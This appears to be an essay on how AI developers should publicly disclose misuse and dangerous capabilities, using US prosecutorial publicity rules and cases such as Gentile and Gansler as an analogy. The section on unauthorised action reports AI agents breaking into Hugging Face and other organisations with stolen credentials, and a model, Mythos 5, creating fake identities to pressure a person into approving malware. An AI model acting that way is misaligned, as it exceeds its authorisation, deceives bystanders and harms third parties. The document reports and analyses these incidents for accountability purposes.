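# Public disclosure of AI misuse and dangerous capabilities: norms and limits

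## Who finds misuse and dangerous capabilities, and who needs to hear of them

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), mostly offer them as online services. Customers' requests pass through the company's own systems, so its staff can notice when somebody uses a model to run a fraud or break into a network. The companies also test their models for abilities that could do serious harm in the wrong hands. Developers therefore learn things that other people need to know and usually cannot find out for themselves. They have to decide whether to disclose this knowledge, to whom, when, and in how much detail. Legislatures have begun to impose some reporting duties, but no professional body can investigate AI developers and punish them, for example by revoking a licence, so much depends on norms that the companies set for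 themselves.

Misuse means that a person or group uses an AI model to do harm, or breaks the developer's rules in a harmful way. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause serious harm if misused, such as breaking into networks or helping to make a biological weapon. How much a capability matters depends on its uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with the model than without it. For example, a model that only repeats what any chemistry textbook contains gives a would-be poisoner very little uplift.

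### How a developer finds out

Much of the search for misuse is automatic. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one such system. Classifiers, which are versions of Claude prompted or trained for the purpose, check conversations for particular kinds of violation as they happen. Some misuse is visible only across many messages. For example, ten thousand messages praising a politician from a handful of accounts may be an influence operation, an organised attempt to sway opinion under false identities. So Anthropic also summarises each exchange and analyses the summaries for patterns across an account. Human investigators take the most severe cases. They compare bursts of account activity with ordinary use, check them against data from outside the company, and watch the hacker forums and messaging platforms where offenders may operate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering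 malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes this intelligence work as a safety net for harms that standard detection misses.

Tips also lead to investigations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts that the company began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. The users ran romance, investment and gambling scams with the model's help, and posed as police demanding fines.

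Attribution is the claim, made with a stated degree of confidence, that a particular person, company or state was behind an act. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists it as a separate step from detection, which the company takes only where the evidence allows. OpenAI, for example, placed the scam accounts "very likely" in Cambodia and "likely" in or around the city of Poipet. The evidence at this stage is largely a record of what users typed, and users can lie. OpenAI could not verify the losses that the scammers mentioned in their conversations. In October 2026 it reported on a Russian influence operation whose operators, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*, had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they had no part in but could take credit for.

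Knowledge of dangerous capabilities comes mainly from tests. Before a release, Anthropic works with government bodies and private firms to measure how much its models could help people in areas such as cyber attacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Staff found a more mundane risk when they tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, which could help people produce and spread spam. Before launch, they built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspect accounts. Tests can't anticipate everything customers will try, so the company continues to monitor the tool after launch.

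Even testing a model before release may be too late. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that a model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal it, employees may abuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody gave it. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before their own staff use a model widely.

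### Misuse, capability and unauthorised action

A series of findings that fit neither description began in July 2026. On 21 July OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had, on its own, broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists the disclosures that followed. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and said on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during security exercises. Meta and Google made similar admissions in August and September. The developers or their contractors were testing the models at the time, and no customer was involved.

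A developer may find that a user has misused its model, that tests have shown a dangerous capability, or that its own model has done harm while acting without authorisation. When a user misuses the model, the developer is a witness to someone else's act, and there is a person to accuse. When a test reveals a capability, there is no culprit or victim yet, and the main worry is that describing it would help an imitator. When its own model has done the harm, the developer itself has something to answer for, and it also keeps the logs that would show what happened.

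One event can fall into two of these categories. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a simulated network. Anthropic disclosed on 23 October that the model had created fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malware. This was both an unauthorised act against a bystander and evidence of a skill in deception that a criminal might want to use.

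Outsiders usually see only part of such events, if they see anything. The target of a scam sees the messages but cannot tell which model wrote them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and suspected an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself, such as running programs). A week later, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own. Transluce, a research lab, found traces of failed hacking attempts on Library and Archives Canada from May and June 2026. The attempts resembled activity the lab had already attributed to OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently link them to those agents. The developer holds the records that would settle such a question. Capability tests are even harder for outsiders to see, because they take place inside the company or with a few selected partners, sometimes on models the company has not announced.

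### Who can act on a finding

Victims can change passwords, stop payments, look for stolen data and warn their own customers, and some will want compensation. Most of these steps are less useful the later they are taken. The makers of affected software can repair the flaw, which victims usually cannot, so security researchers practise coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell those who can fix a problem and then tell the public after an agreed time. This clearly suits an unknown flaw like the one in the Hugging Face intrusion, because anyone who hears of it before it is repaired can use it too.

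Other AI developers can search their own services for the same offenders. To do this, they need indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as a web domain or a file's fingerprint, that let defenders recognise an attacker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that one company's ban is often not enough because the people behind an operation may use different models at different points in their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use with other models, so closing its ChatGPT accounts would not by itself have stopped the videos.

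A company can close an account, but it has no police powers. Governments can investigate, make arrests, warn other targets and eventually legislate.

The public uses the information less directly. People who know how a common scam works may recognise it when they encounter it, and, in METR's example, people who know that image models can produce convincing photographs can distrust a photograph. Customers, journalists and voters can also use the information to judge the developer. METR thinks that if a company imposes risks on the public, the public deserves to know what the company is doing to reduce them, and independent experts should scrutinise those measures.

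### Private notification and public disclosure

Developers can privately notify chosen recipients who can act on a finding, or disclose it publicly to everyone, including the offender. They often do both. OpenAI passed signals about the Cambodian network to other companies and to the authorities, and also published the case. Anthropic contacted the three organisations that its models had entered but did not name them publicly.

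The Tumbler Ridge case concerned private notification of the police. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a user from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, in June 2025, and staff reviewed it. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. In February 2026 the user killed eight people. By then OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, to allow for users who do not discuss a target, a means and a time, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account under the new protocol. Gulf News reported in *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for not having alerted the police.

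How the company reached its decision is in dispute. British Columbia sued in September 2026, alleging that reviewers had found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that OpenAI's leadership declined (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Other suits, which Bond (2026) describes in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, allege that the company's global affairs team overruled such advice. OpenAI denies those claims, which remain unproven. Whether or not they are true, a public report in June 2025 would have exposed a user and probably would not have prevented harm, but a call to the police might have. Developers therefore need separate thresholds for private notification and publication.

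Outsiders cannot easily check whether private notification happened or how promptly. In September 2026, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal on 18 June, and he complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. Google confirmed in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. According to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, OpenAI refused British Columbia officials' request to see the Tumbler Ridge conversations, though it had given them to the federal police after the shooting. Publicity can also give a developer information it lacks. OpenAI discovered the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second ChatGPT account only after the attacker's name became public.

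Some public disclosure has become routine through two kinds of document, threat reports and system cards. A threat report is a developer's published account of misuse it found and stopped. OpenAI began issuing them in February 2024 and had covered more than 40 networks by its October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025, and a much longer one, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in September 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same month, covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. OpenAI has lately published both collections, such as its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), and reports on single cases, such as *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), from August 2026. A system card is published with a model and describes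 its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI issued one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and by August 2025 Anthropic was releasing them with each new model family. Harm by developers' own models has come out more haphazardly, through company posts, an answer to a newspaper and a prime minister's announcement.

### The interests in conflict

A prompt, detailed warning protects the most people, but its details can also create an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. For example, an account of how a criminal got past a model's safeguards reveals a weakness that defenders can fix and other criminals can exploit. METR argues for openness but accepts that transparency sometimes reduces security. It compares dangerous capabilities to newly discovered software flaws, which a responsible finder does not announce immediately.

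Warning the authorities can also conflict with users' privacy. OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside the European Union and the United States allowed but did not require the company to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. Lawyers for the Tumbler Ridge families allege that the company stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". Though meant as an accusation, this also describes a real difficulty. Most people who write violent things to a chatbot presumably never act on them, so a company that set its threshold low enough to catch someone who will act would also report many harmless users to the police.

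A company can have commercial reasons either to disclose misuse and dangerous capabilities or to keep quiet about them. Keeping quiet spares it embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits, while a threat report can advertise its vigilance and news of an alarming capability can advertise its product. In either case, the company is less accountable if it alone chooses which findings other people see.

Disclosure can also be unfair to the people a developer accuses, who get no hearing before it publishes. OpenAI acknowledged that the people running the Cambodian scams might be victims of trafficking, and that it could not determine every individual's circumstances. In its October report on the Russian operation, it named a front organisation, the Social Research Center, whose employees in Latin America had apparently worked there in good faith without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made their innocence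 clear and did not identify the ultimate operators. Even so, an employer who later sees the Center on a former employee's CV may remember the accusation and forget that OpenAI cleared the staff. The former employee would have trouble answering the accusation, since much of the evidence is in ChatGPT accounts that only OpenAI can read.

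## What legal ethics allows a lawyer to say in public

Accusations that the target cannot answer are also a problem in criminal law. A prosecutor may have evidence that nobody outside the police has seen, while the accused waits months for a trial at which to reply. In the meantime, professional rules in the United States limit lawyers' extrajudicial statements, meaning what they say about a case outside court, for instance to the press.

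The American Bar Association (ABA), a national association of lawyers, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. The rules become binding only when a state adopts them, and states often change the wording. State courts discipline lawyers who break the adopted rules, with penalties ranging from a private reprimand to disbarment, the loss of the right to practise. Model Rule 3.6 applies to every lawyer in a case and protects the fairness of the trial. Model Rule 3.8(f) applies only to prosecutors and protects accused people from needless public condemnation.

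### Protecting the trial

Rule 3.6 covers lawyers who are or have been involved in investigating or litigating a matter, and their colleagues in the same firm or agency. Nebraska's version, the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.6. Trial publicity*, prohibits them from making a statement that they know, or reasonably should know, will reach the public and have "a substantial likelihood of materially prejudicing" a proceeding. It does not prohibit statements that have only a remote chance of causing prejudice or would have only a trivial effect on the trial.

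The main worry is that publicity will influence the jury. Jurors should decide a case on the evidence the judge admits, and judges exclude some evidence, such as a confession the police obtained unlawfully. Excluding a confession may achieve little if a lawyer has already described it on television. The American Bar Association's *Comment on Rule 3.6* gives this as a reason for limiting publicity, but it also recognises that the public has a right to know about threats to its safety and an interest in how courts work. Lawyers with no part in a case may comment freely, because their views can be valuable and are unlikely to affect the outcome.

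Despite the general ban, the rule allows a lawyer to state the charge or claim, the identity of the people involved (unless another law forbids it), the contents of public records, the fact that an investigation is in progress, and the result of any step in the case. A lawyer may also ask the public for help in obtaining evidence, and may warn of danger from a person involved in the case if there is reason to believe that substantial harm is likely. In criminal cases, a lawyer may also state the time and place of an arrest and any information that would help the police catch a suspect.

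The ABA's comment also lists six subjects that are more likely than not to cause prejudice:

- the character, credibility or criminal record of a party, suspect or witness, or a witness's identity or expected testimony
- a confession, a refusal to make a statement, or a possible guilty plea
- the results of a test, a refusal to take one, or the nature of the physical evidence
- any opinion about a suspect's guilt or innocence
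- information that a court will probably exclude and that could seriously prejudice a trial
- the fact that someone faces a criminal charge, unless the lawyer explains that a charge is only an accusation and that the law presumes the defendant innocent.

For example, a prosecutor may announce that the police arrested a man on Tuesday for burglary, if she adds this explanation. She should not add that he failed a lie detector test or that he has done this before.

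The risk that a statement will prejudice a case also depends on the type of proceeding. Criminal jury trials are the most sensitive to publicity, civil trials may be less so, and hearings without a jury may be even less so. Some jurisdictions have narrowed the rule. The D.C. Bar's *Rule 3.6* applies only to a "serious and imminent threat" of material prejudice, and the Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 3.6 Trial Publicity* covers only criminal matters and protects only jury trials.

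A lawyer may also reply to damaging publicity that neither the lawyer nor the client started, if a reasonable lawyer would think a reply necessary to protect the client from substantial undue prejudice. The reply may contain only what is needed to reduce the damage. For example, if the police tell reporters that a suspect has no alibi, the defence lawyer may say that the suspect does have one, but should not also attack the character of an unrelated witness.

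### Protecting the accused from condemnation

A prosecutor can comply with Rule 3.6 and still needlessly harm an accused person. Suppose a prosecutor calls the defendant a parasite at a press conference before a trial without a jury. The judge can probably ignore the insult, but the defendant's employer and neighbours may not.

Paragraph (f) of the American Bar Association's *Rule 3.8 Special Responsibilities of a Prosecutor* addresses this second harm. It ordinarily bars prosecutors from making out-of-court comments that have a substantial likelihood of heightening public condemnation of the accused. A comment is exempt only if the public needs it to understand the "nature and extent of the prosecutor's action" and it also serves "a legitimate law enforcement purpose".

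A statement has to meet both conditions. A lurid account of a defendant's past might deter other offenders, which is arguably a law enforcement purpose, but the public does not need it to understand what the prosecutor has done. A prosecutor who describes her part in an old case to help her re-election may inform the public about her actions, but her statement does not serve a law enforcement purpose.

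A comment in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.8. Special responsibilities of a prosecutor* explains the clause. An indictment, or formal criminal charge, will have severe consequences for the accused however carefully a prosecutor announces it, but prosecutors can avoid the additional harm from remarks with no law enforcement purpose. The comment leaves them free to make any statement that Rule 3.6 expressly permits, including a warning of danger. It does not define a legitimate law enforcement purpose, although the statements permitted by Rule 3.6 suggest some, such as finding a fugitive or obtaining evidence. The D.C. Bar's *Rules of Professional Conduct* add, as a reason for restraint, that publicity can give people the impression that someone is guilty before anyone has proved it.

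Prosecutors must also take reasonable care to stop police officers, investigators and others who assist them from making statements that the prosecutors could not make themselves. Cautioning these people is usually enough. Without this duty, a prosecutor could let a detective make the damaging remarks instead.

These restrictions reflect the prosecutor's role. According to the Nebraska comment, a prosecutor is a "minister of justice" and not simply an advocate, and so must see that the defendant receives fair procedure. But the National District Attorneys Association (2012) also describes keeping the public informed as one of a prosecutor's duties, so a prosecutor who refused every interview would be neglecting part of the job.

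### Gentile v. State Bar of Nevada

Limits on what lawyers may say can conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this problem in *Gentile v. State Bar of Nevada* (1991).

In 1987, about four kilograms of cocaine and almost $300,000 in travellers' cheques went missing from a Las Vegas safety deposit vault where undercover police had kept them. The sheriff first named police officers and the vault company's employees as suspects. The police later said they had cleared the two detectives with access to the box, and reporters learned both had passed lie detector tests. Suspicion moved to the owner of the vault company, Grady Sanders, whose business closed after customers left.

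When a grand jury indicted Sanders in February 1988, his lawyer, Dominic Gentile, called a press conference. He and two colleagues had spent several hours the previous evening studying Nevada's version of Rule 3.6. Gentile told reporters that Sanders was innocent and a "scapegoat", and that a detective, Steve Scholl, was the person most likely to have taken the drugs and cheques. He described four of the other alleged victims as "known drug dealers and convicted money launderers". When a reporter asked him to go through their backgrounds, he replied that ethics prohibited it.

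A jury acquitted Sanders six months later. When the judge asked potential jurors about publicity, none recalled Gentile or his press conference. Nevada's bar authorities still found that Gentile had broken the rule and recommended a private reprimand, and the state's supreme court agreed.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision through two different five-to-four majorities. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor was the only member of both.

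One majority, led by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, upheld the "substantial likelihood" standard. A state must show a much more immediate danger to stop the press from commenting on a trial. The majority held that a state can meet a less demanding test to restrict lawyers in a pending case, because they have special access to information and people are likely to treat what they say as authoritative. It also considered Nevada's restriction narrow because it applied only to statements substantially likely to cause material prejudice, treated all points of view alike, and merely delayed the lawyers' comments until after the trial.

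The other majority, led by Justice Anthony Kennedy, found Nevada's rule too vague as the state court interpreted it. The rule allowed a lawyer to describe the "general" nature of a defence "without elaboration", even if it would otherwise prohibit the description. It did not make clear where a general description ended and elaboration began. Gentile had studied the rule and tried to obey it, and the authorities still punished him. Vague limits on speech also make it easier for officials to punish their critics selectively, and Gentile had been criticising the police.

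The justices disagreed about how harmful Gentile's comments were. Kennedy and three colleagues thought they posed no real threat to a trial six months away. They also doubted that a state may restrict speech because listeners are likely to believe it, since that credibility is also what makes well-informed speech valuable. Rehnquist and three others, dissenting on vagueness, replied that no sensible person would think a lawyer who named a detective as the probable thief had made a general statement without elaboration.

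### Two prosecutors before disciplinary courts

Gentile was defending an individual against the police. *Attorney Grievance Commission v. Gansler*, a decision of Maryland's highest court written by Battaglia (2003), concerned what a prosecutor had said about three defendants. The prosecutor was Douglas Gansler, the elected State's Attorney for Montgomery County. Of the defendants, Albert Cook was suspected of killing a jogger, Robert Lucas was suspected of killing a priest, and James Perry was awaiting a retrial over three murders.

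| What Gansler said | Did he break Rule 3.6? | The court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cook had confessed with "incredible details that only the murderer would have known" | Yes | The police had not yet filed charges, and a judge might later exclude the confession |
| "[W]e have found the person who committed the crime" (about Lucas), and a similar remark about Cook | Yes | These were opinions about guilt, and a prosecutor's opinion has the authority of the government |
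| He had decided to offer Perry a plea bargain | Yes | Potential jurors could infer that the chief prosecutor thought Perry was guilty |
| Shoe prints linked Cook and Lucas to the crime scenes | No | A television report and a charging document had already revealed this evidence |
| Lucas had confessed | No | The confession was in the charging document |
| Lucas had a record that included residential burglaries | No | The court inferred that the convictions were in publicly accessible court records |

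A reporter and a police captain had already said that Cook had confessed, but they had said nothing more about the confession. Gansler described it at length and made it sound reliable. He told reporters that Cook had slept well afterwards and had then retraced the crime at the scene while police filmed him.

Maryland's rule still contained the phrase "without elaboration", which the ABA had dropped after *Gentile*. The rule allowed lawyers to repeat information from "a public record", but the two sides' experts disagreed about what this covered. The court therefore gave Gansler the benefit of the broadest reading, which included anything already in the public domain. It limited the term in future cases to government records that an ordinary citizen may lawfully see. Otherwise, a prosecutor could encourage somebody else to leak a fact and then repeat it freely.

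The judge who first heard the evidence had found only one violation, the comments about Perry's plea offer, partly because she saw no sign that the other remarks had caused prejudice. The higher court rejected this approach and assessed the likelihood of harm at the time Gansler spoke, regardless of what happened later. It issued what the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2003) described as the first formal public reprimand of a prosecutor in Maryland.

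At the time, Maryland had not adopted the clause about public condemnation in Rule 3.8(f). Indiana had, and in *Matter of Brizzi* (2012) its supreme court publicly reprimanded Carl Brizzi, formerly the chief prosecutor in Indianapolis, for breaking both rules in public statements about two murder cases. In one case, in which seven people had died in a single house, he said that the evidence was overwhelming and that it would be a travesty not to seek the death penalty. He could have told the public that he would seek the death penalty without making either remark. Regulators almost never sanction prosecutors, as the legal scholar Ortman notes.

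### People who face no charge

Cook, Lucas and Perry could at least contest the evidence in court. When prosecutors publicly accuse someone without charging them, that person has no trial at which to reply.

*United States v. Briggs* (1975) arose from the prosecution of anti-war activists for an alleged plot to disrupt the 1972 Republican convention. The grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges, had also named people in the indictment as conspirators without charging them. A federal appeals court ordered that the names of those who appealed be removed. It reasoned that the accusation could damage their reputations and job prospects, that they had no forum in which to clear themselves, and that no government interest was strong enough to justify naming them.

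The US Justice Department has a similar policy in its Justice Manual, the internal guidance for federal prosecutors. Without a significant justification, prosecutors generally should not name unindicted co-conspirators in an indictment, and can refer instead to "another person". In plea and sentencing hearings, the policy also covers descriptions specific enough to identify the person. Outsiders cannot enforce the manual in court, so the restraint depends largely on discipline within the department.

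The best-known breach came from James Comey, then the director of the FBI. On 5 July 2016, shortly before Hillary Clinton became the Democratic candidate for president, he announced on television that the FBI would recommend no charges against her for using a private email server as secretary of state. He also said that she and her colleagues had been "extremely careless" in handling highly classified information. He had not told the attorney general beforehand what he would say.

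Comey defended the statement by arguing that the case was of exceptional public interest and that people needed an explanation they could trust. This is a serious argument, since it is hard to explain a decision not to charge someone without mentioning some of the facts. But the Justice Department's Inspector General, who investigates misconduct within the department, rejected it in a June 2018 report. He found that Comey had departed from longstanding practice by criticising the conduct of an uncharged person, and that he had been insubordinate in concealing his plans from his superiors. The Inspector General found no evidence that political bias motivated the statement, which suggests that an official can breach this restraint while sincerely trying to be open.

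### Four questions for an AI developer

A developer can adapt these rules into four questions and ask them about each sentence of a draft announcement:

1. Does the statement report what we did?
2. Is each detail needed?
3. Which proper purpose does it serve?
4. Whom does it condemn without a hearing?

A developer that has found misuse knows at first hand whether it closed accounts, warned victims, informed the police or changed its safeguards. It usually has to infer who the users were, what they wanted and what happened outside its service, such as how much money the Cambodian scammers took. But some useful statements, such as a warning that a fraud is still in progress, go beyond the developer's own actions. Rule 3.6 expressly permits lawyers to warn of danger, and a developer should be able to do the same. So a "no" to the first question is a reason to look harder at the other three,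 but need not rule the statement out.

The second question applies to each detail separately, because a justified announcement can contain unjustified details. Gansler made this mistake with Cook's confession. If a developer bans a user who has been writing fake invoices, publishing the wording of the invoices may help businesses recognise them. If the same user also asked the model for advice about his divorce, disclosing that would help nobody, so the report should leave it out.

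A prosecutor's proper purpose in speaking publicly is law enforcement. The nearest equivalents for a developer are helping victims protect themselves, helping other companies find the same offenders, assisting the authorities, and letting the public judge whether the developer's safeguards work. Advertising is not a proper purpose, though a statement that serves one of these purposes may also flatter the company. One way to check a statement's purpose is to ask whether the developer would still publish it if it made the company look bad.

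The fourth question also covers people whom a report does not name. The Justice Manual's policy on specific descriptions is relevant because a job title and a small town can identify someone as surely as a name. A report can also harm people whom the developer regards as innocent, such as the employees of the Russian front organisation that OpenAI named. If the accusation is necessary, the developer can at least adapt the explanation that Rule 3.6 calls for when a lawyer announces a charge, by saying that the accusation is its own conclusion and that no court has tested it.

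A developer can also adopt the limit on replies. If a newspaper claims that a company ignored a dangerous user for a year, the company should be free to say that it in fact closed the account within a day. It would not need to publish the rest of the user's conversations to do so.

The questions work best for misuse by customers, because a suspected customer is in a similar position to the defendant in a criminal case. They help less when a test reveals a dangerous capability, because usually nobody is accused, and Rules 3.6 and 3.8(f) offer no way to measure the risk that an announcement will help a criminal.

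When a developer's own model has caused harm, the developer is closer to the suspect than to the prosecutor, so it has a motive to draw attention to other people's mistakes, such as a contractor's faulty test or a victim's weak passwords. It may need to mention some of these mistakes to explain what happened. But under the first question, the developer should begin with what its own model and staff did, and under the fourth, it should hesitate before blaming anyone who has not seen the logs.

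### Where the analogy fails

Developers most resemble prosecutors in the two features that Rehnquist's majority relied on in *Gentile*: they have special access to information, and readers are likely to treat their statements as authoritative. In one respect their advantage is greater than a prosecutor's, because a defence lawyer can obtain much of the prosecution's evidence and challenge it in court, while a banned user may have no way to see the developer's analysis. But Kennedy's reply to Rehnquist also applies to developers. Special knowledge makes a speaker worth hearing, so it is a better reason to speak accurately than to stay silent.

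In most misuse cases there is no trial to protect, which removes the main reason for Rule 3.6. Offenders may be abroad or unidentified, and the police may never make an arrest. Rehnquist defended the restriction partly on the ground that it only postponed lawyers' comments, but a developer that waited for a verdict might never publish. If there is an arrest, the ABA's list of six risky subjects becomes relevant, because potential jurors may have read the developer's report.

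An accusation is also more damaging in one way without a trial, because the accused has no chance of acquittal. Sanders lost his business, but a jury eventually acquitted him. A person whom a developer wrongly accuses is more like the people in *Briggs*, who had no such chance. A developer therefore has less reason than a prosecutor to delay an announcement, but more reason to be careful about what it says about people.

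A developer also has no public office. This matters partly because a prosecutor's other duties make the limits on speech fairer. Under other parts of Rule 3.8, prosecutors must give the defence any evidence they know of that tends to negate guilt. If they learn of new, credible and material evidence that a convicted person is probably innocent, they must promptly disclose it to a court or another appropriate authority. A developer that adopted only the four questions would take on neither duty, so it could write in a restrained tone and still leave out evidence that pointed to somebody else. To come closer to the prosecutor's position, it would have to report the main evidence against its conclusion and correct its mistakes publicly.

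Developers have something to sell, and their reports can double as advertising. Prosecutors have self-interest too, since many of them, like Gansler, have to win elections. But others can judge a prosecutor's statement against the purpose of the office. A company chooses its own purposes, and can usually find one that fits a report after publishing it. The company would be more convincing if it wrote down the acceptable purposes in advance.

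People a developer accuses can sue it for defamation, and that risk may make the developer cautious even without a professional rule. Prosecutors have some immunity from civil suits, but the National District Attorneys Association warns that they can lose it by making improper public statements.

*Gentile* would also give limited support to a law that imposed Rule 3.8(f) on AI developers. The Court accepted a lower standard for restricting lawyers' speech because lawyers participate in the justice system and states have long regulated their profession. Neither reason applies to AI companies. If they adopted the norm voluntarily, it would largely avoid the constitutional problem, but vagueness would remain a problem. A company policy that permits "appropriate detail" would give staff as little guidance as "without elaboration" gave Gentile, and would let managers approve flattering reports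 and block embarrassing ones.

The largest gap is that Rules 3.6 and 3.8(f) restrict speech but do not require it. This does limited harm in criminal justice, because the public can usually learn about a case from the indictment and the trial even if the prosecutor says nothing to the press. But a developer that says nothing would pass all four questions, and the public might never learn that the misuse happened.

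## Deciding whether and when to publish a misuse case

Publication is usually the last thing a developer has to decide about a misuse case. The developer first has to stop the activity, preserve the evidence, warn victims and anyone else in danger, and inform the authorities and other developers. The order of these steps can change. If a user seems about to kill someone, for example, the developer should call the police first.

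Anthropic followed roughly this order in responding to an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It told the public in November.

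### Stopping the activity and preserving evidence

A developer can ban an offender immediately or watch first to learn more. Watching may reveal other accounts, victims and accomplices, whereas a banned offender may destroy evidence, open a new account or move to another company's model. But an attacker can do a lot of damage while investigators watch. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials, all in less than six hours.

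Sometimes a developer can avoid this choice by blocking harmful requests while leaving the account open. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by the Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), describes safeguards on the company's most capable models that block such requests, including requests for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The user will notice the refusals, but models refuse many requests anyway, so a refusal reveals less than a ban. If the developer can't block the harm, it is rarely justified in letting a crime continue for the sake of a better investigation.

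A quick ban can also punish an innocent user. OpenAI found in 2025 that a meaningful share of threat activity fell into a "gray zone", where a request to translate a text or build a website could be innocent or part of an operation. Staff then need to look at the rest of the account's activity before they close it.

Before closing an account, staff should copy its conversations, login records and payment details. The police, victims and the accused may need this evidence, and any later public report will depend on it. But the conversations may contain private facts about many people, including some who never used the model, and thieves could steal them. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full record for a limited time, restrict who can read it, and include anything that points away from the suspect.

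The developer should also record who made each decision and why. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the families and OpenAI disagree about who rejected a referral to the police. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calling it "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs was involved in the original decision. A record made at the time would help a court check his claim.

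### Warning victims, the authorities and other developers

A developer should normally warn every target of an attack, not just those with confirmed intrusions, and explain how sure it is about each. GTG-1002, for example, targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. A developer sees only the part of an attack that passes through its own model, so a target that seems to have escaped may have lost data in some other way. Warning every target may cause false alarms, but checking for an intruder usually does an organisation much less harm than failing to notice one. The developer should not send the warning to an email account that the attacker may be reading.

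Sometimes the developer can't tell who the victims are, for example when a scammer's conversations mention only "Linda" and "the dentist". A public warning may then be the only way to reach them, and the developer should publish one early. The warning can be short, because people need to know that callers are pretending to be from their bank but not how the developer found out.

The developer must also choose which authorities to tell. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). In such a case, a report to the local police might alert the offender, so the developer should approach the authorities in the victims' countries instead.

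Companies also limit what they give to governments. In response to a government request, OpenAI (2026) discloses user data only under valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. This protects users from governments that ask for too much. OpenAI received only ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. But the police can ask only about people they already know of, so a developer that notices a threat first has to volunteer the information.

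Other developers may be serving the same offender. Help Net Security describes a China-linked espionage group that used a tool to send its requests to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex. But if a developer warns other companies and the accusation is mistaken, an innocent person could lose access to several services at once, without any explanation. Developers should therefore share technical traces and methods more freely than names and conversations, and the companies that receive them should look for their own evidence before banning anyone.

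### When the police ask a developer to wait

The police may ask a developer not to publish while they investigate, because an announcement could lead suspects to flee, wipe their computers or warn accomplices. But an investigation can last for years, and in the meantime other people may fall for the same fraud. It can also end quietly, and the police have little reason to tell the developer when its silence is no longer useful.

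When the police ask a developer to delay disclosure, the developer should treat publication and private warnings separately. It can usually agree to postpone a report. It should be much more reluctant to delay a warning to a company that is losing data, and it should not leave a person in physical danger unwarned unless the police are already protecting them. It should ask for the request in writing, with a reason and a review date. When it publishes, it can explain that it waited because the police asked, so that readers don't mistake the delay for a cover-up.

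If the police have made no request, the risk of alerting attackers depends on what they already know. Before the developer bans their accounts, almost any announcement would warn them. After the bans, they know they have been caught, but they may not know which of their mistakes exposed them or which of their other accounts the developer is still watching. The developer can often publish then and leave out those details.

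### Choosing which cases to publish

Once the people in danger have been told what they need to know, the developer can consider whether the case would also be useful to others. Most cases are not worth a separate announcement. Good reasons to announce one include novelty, scale, usefulness to defenders and evidence of a wider pattern.

Novelty can justify publishing a case that did little harm. In August 2026 OpenAI described Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Its website contained copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people, but OpenAI considered its construction unusually elaborate. Publishing such a case lets other companies look for the method before somebody uses it more successfully. But it also gives an obscure operation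 more readers than it could attract on its own, which may benefit its sponsors.

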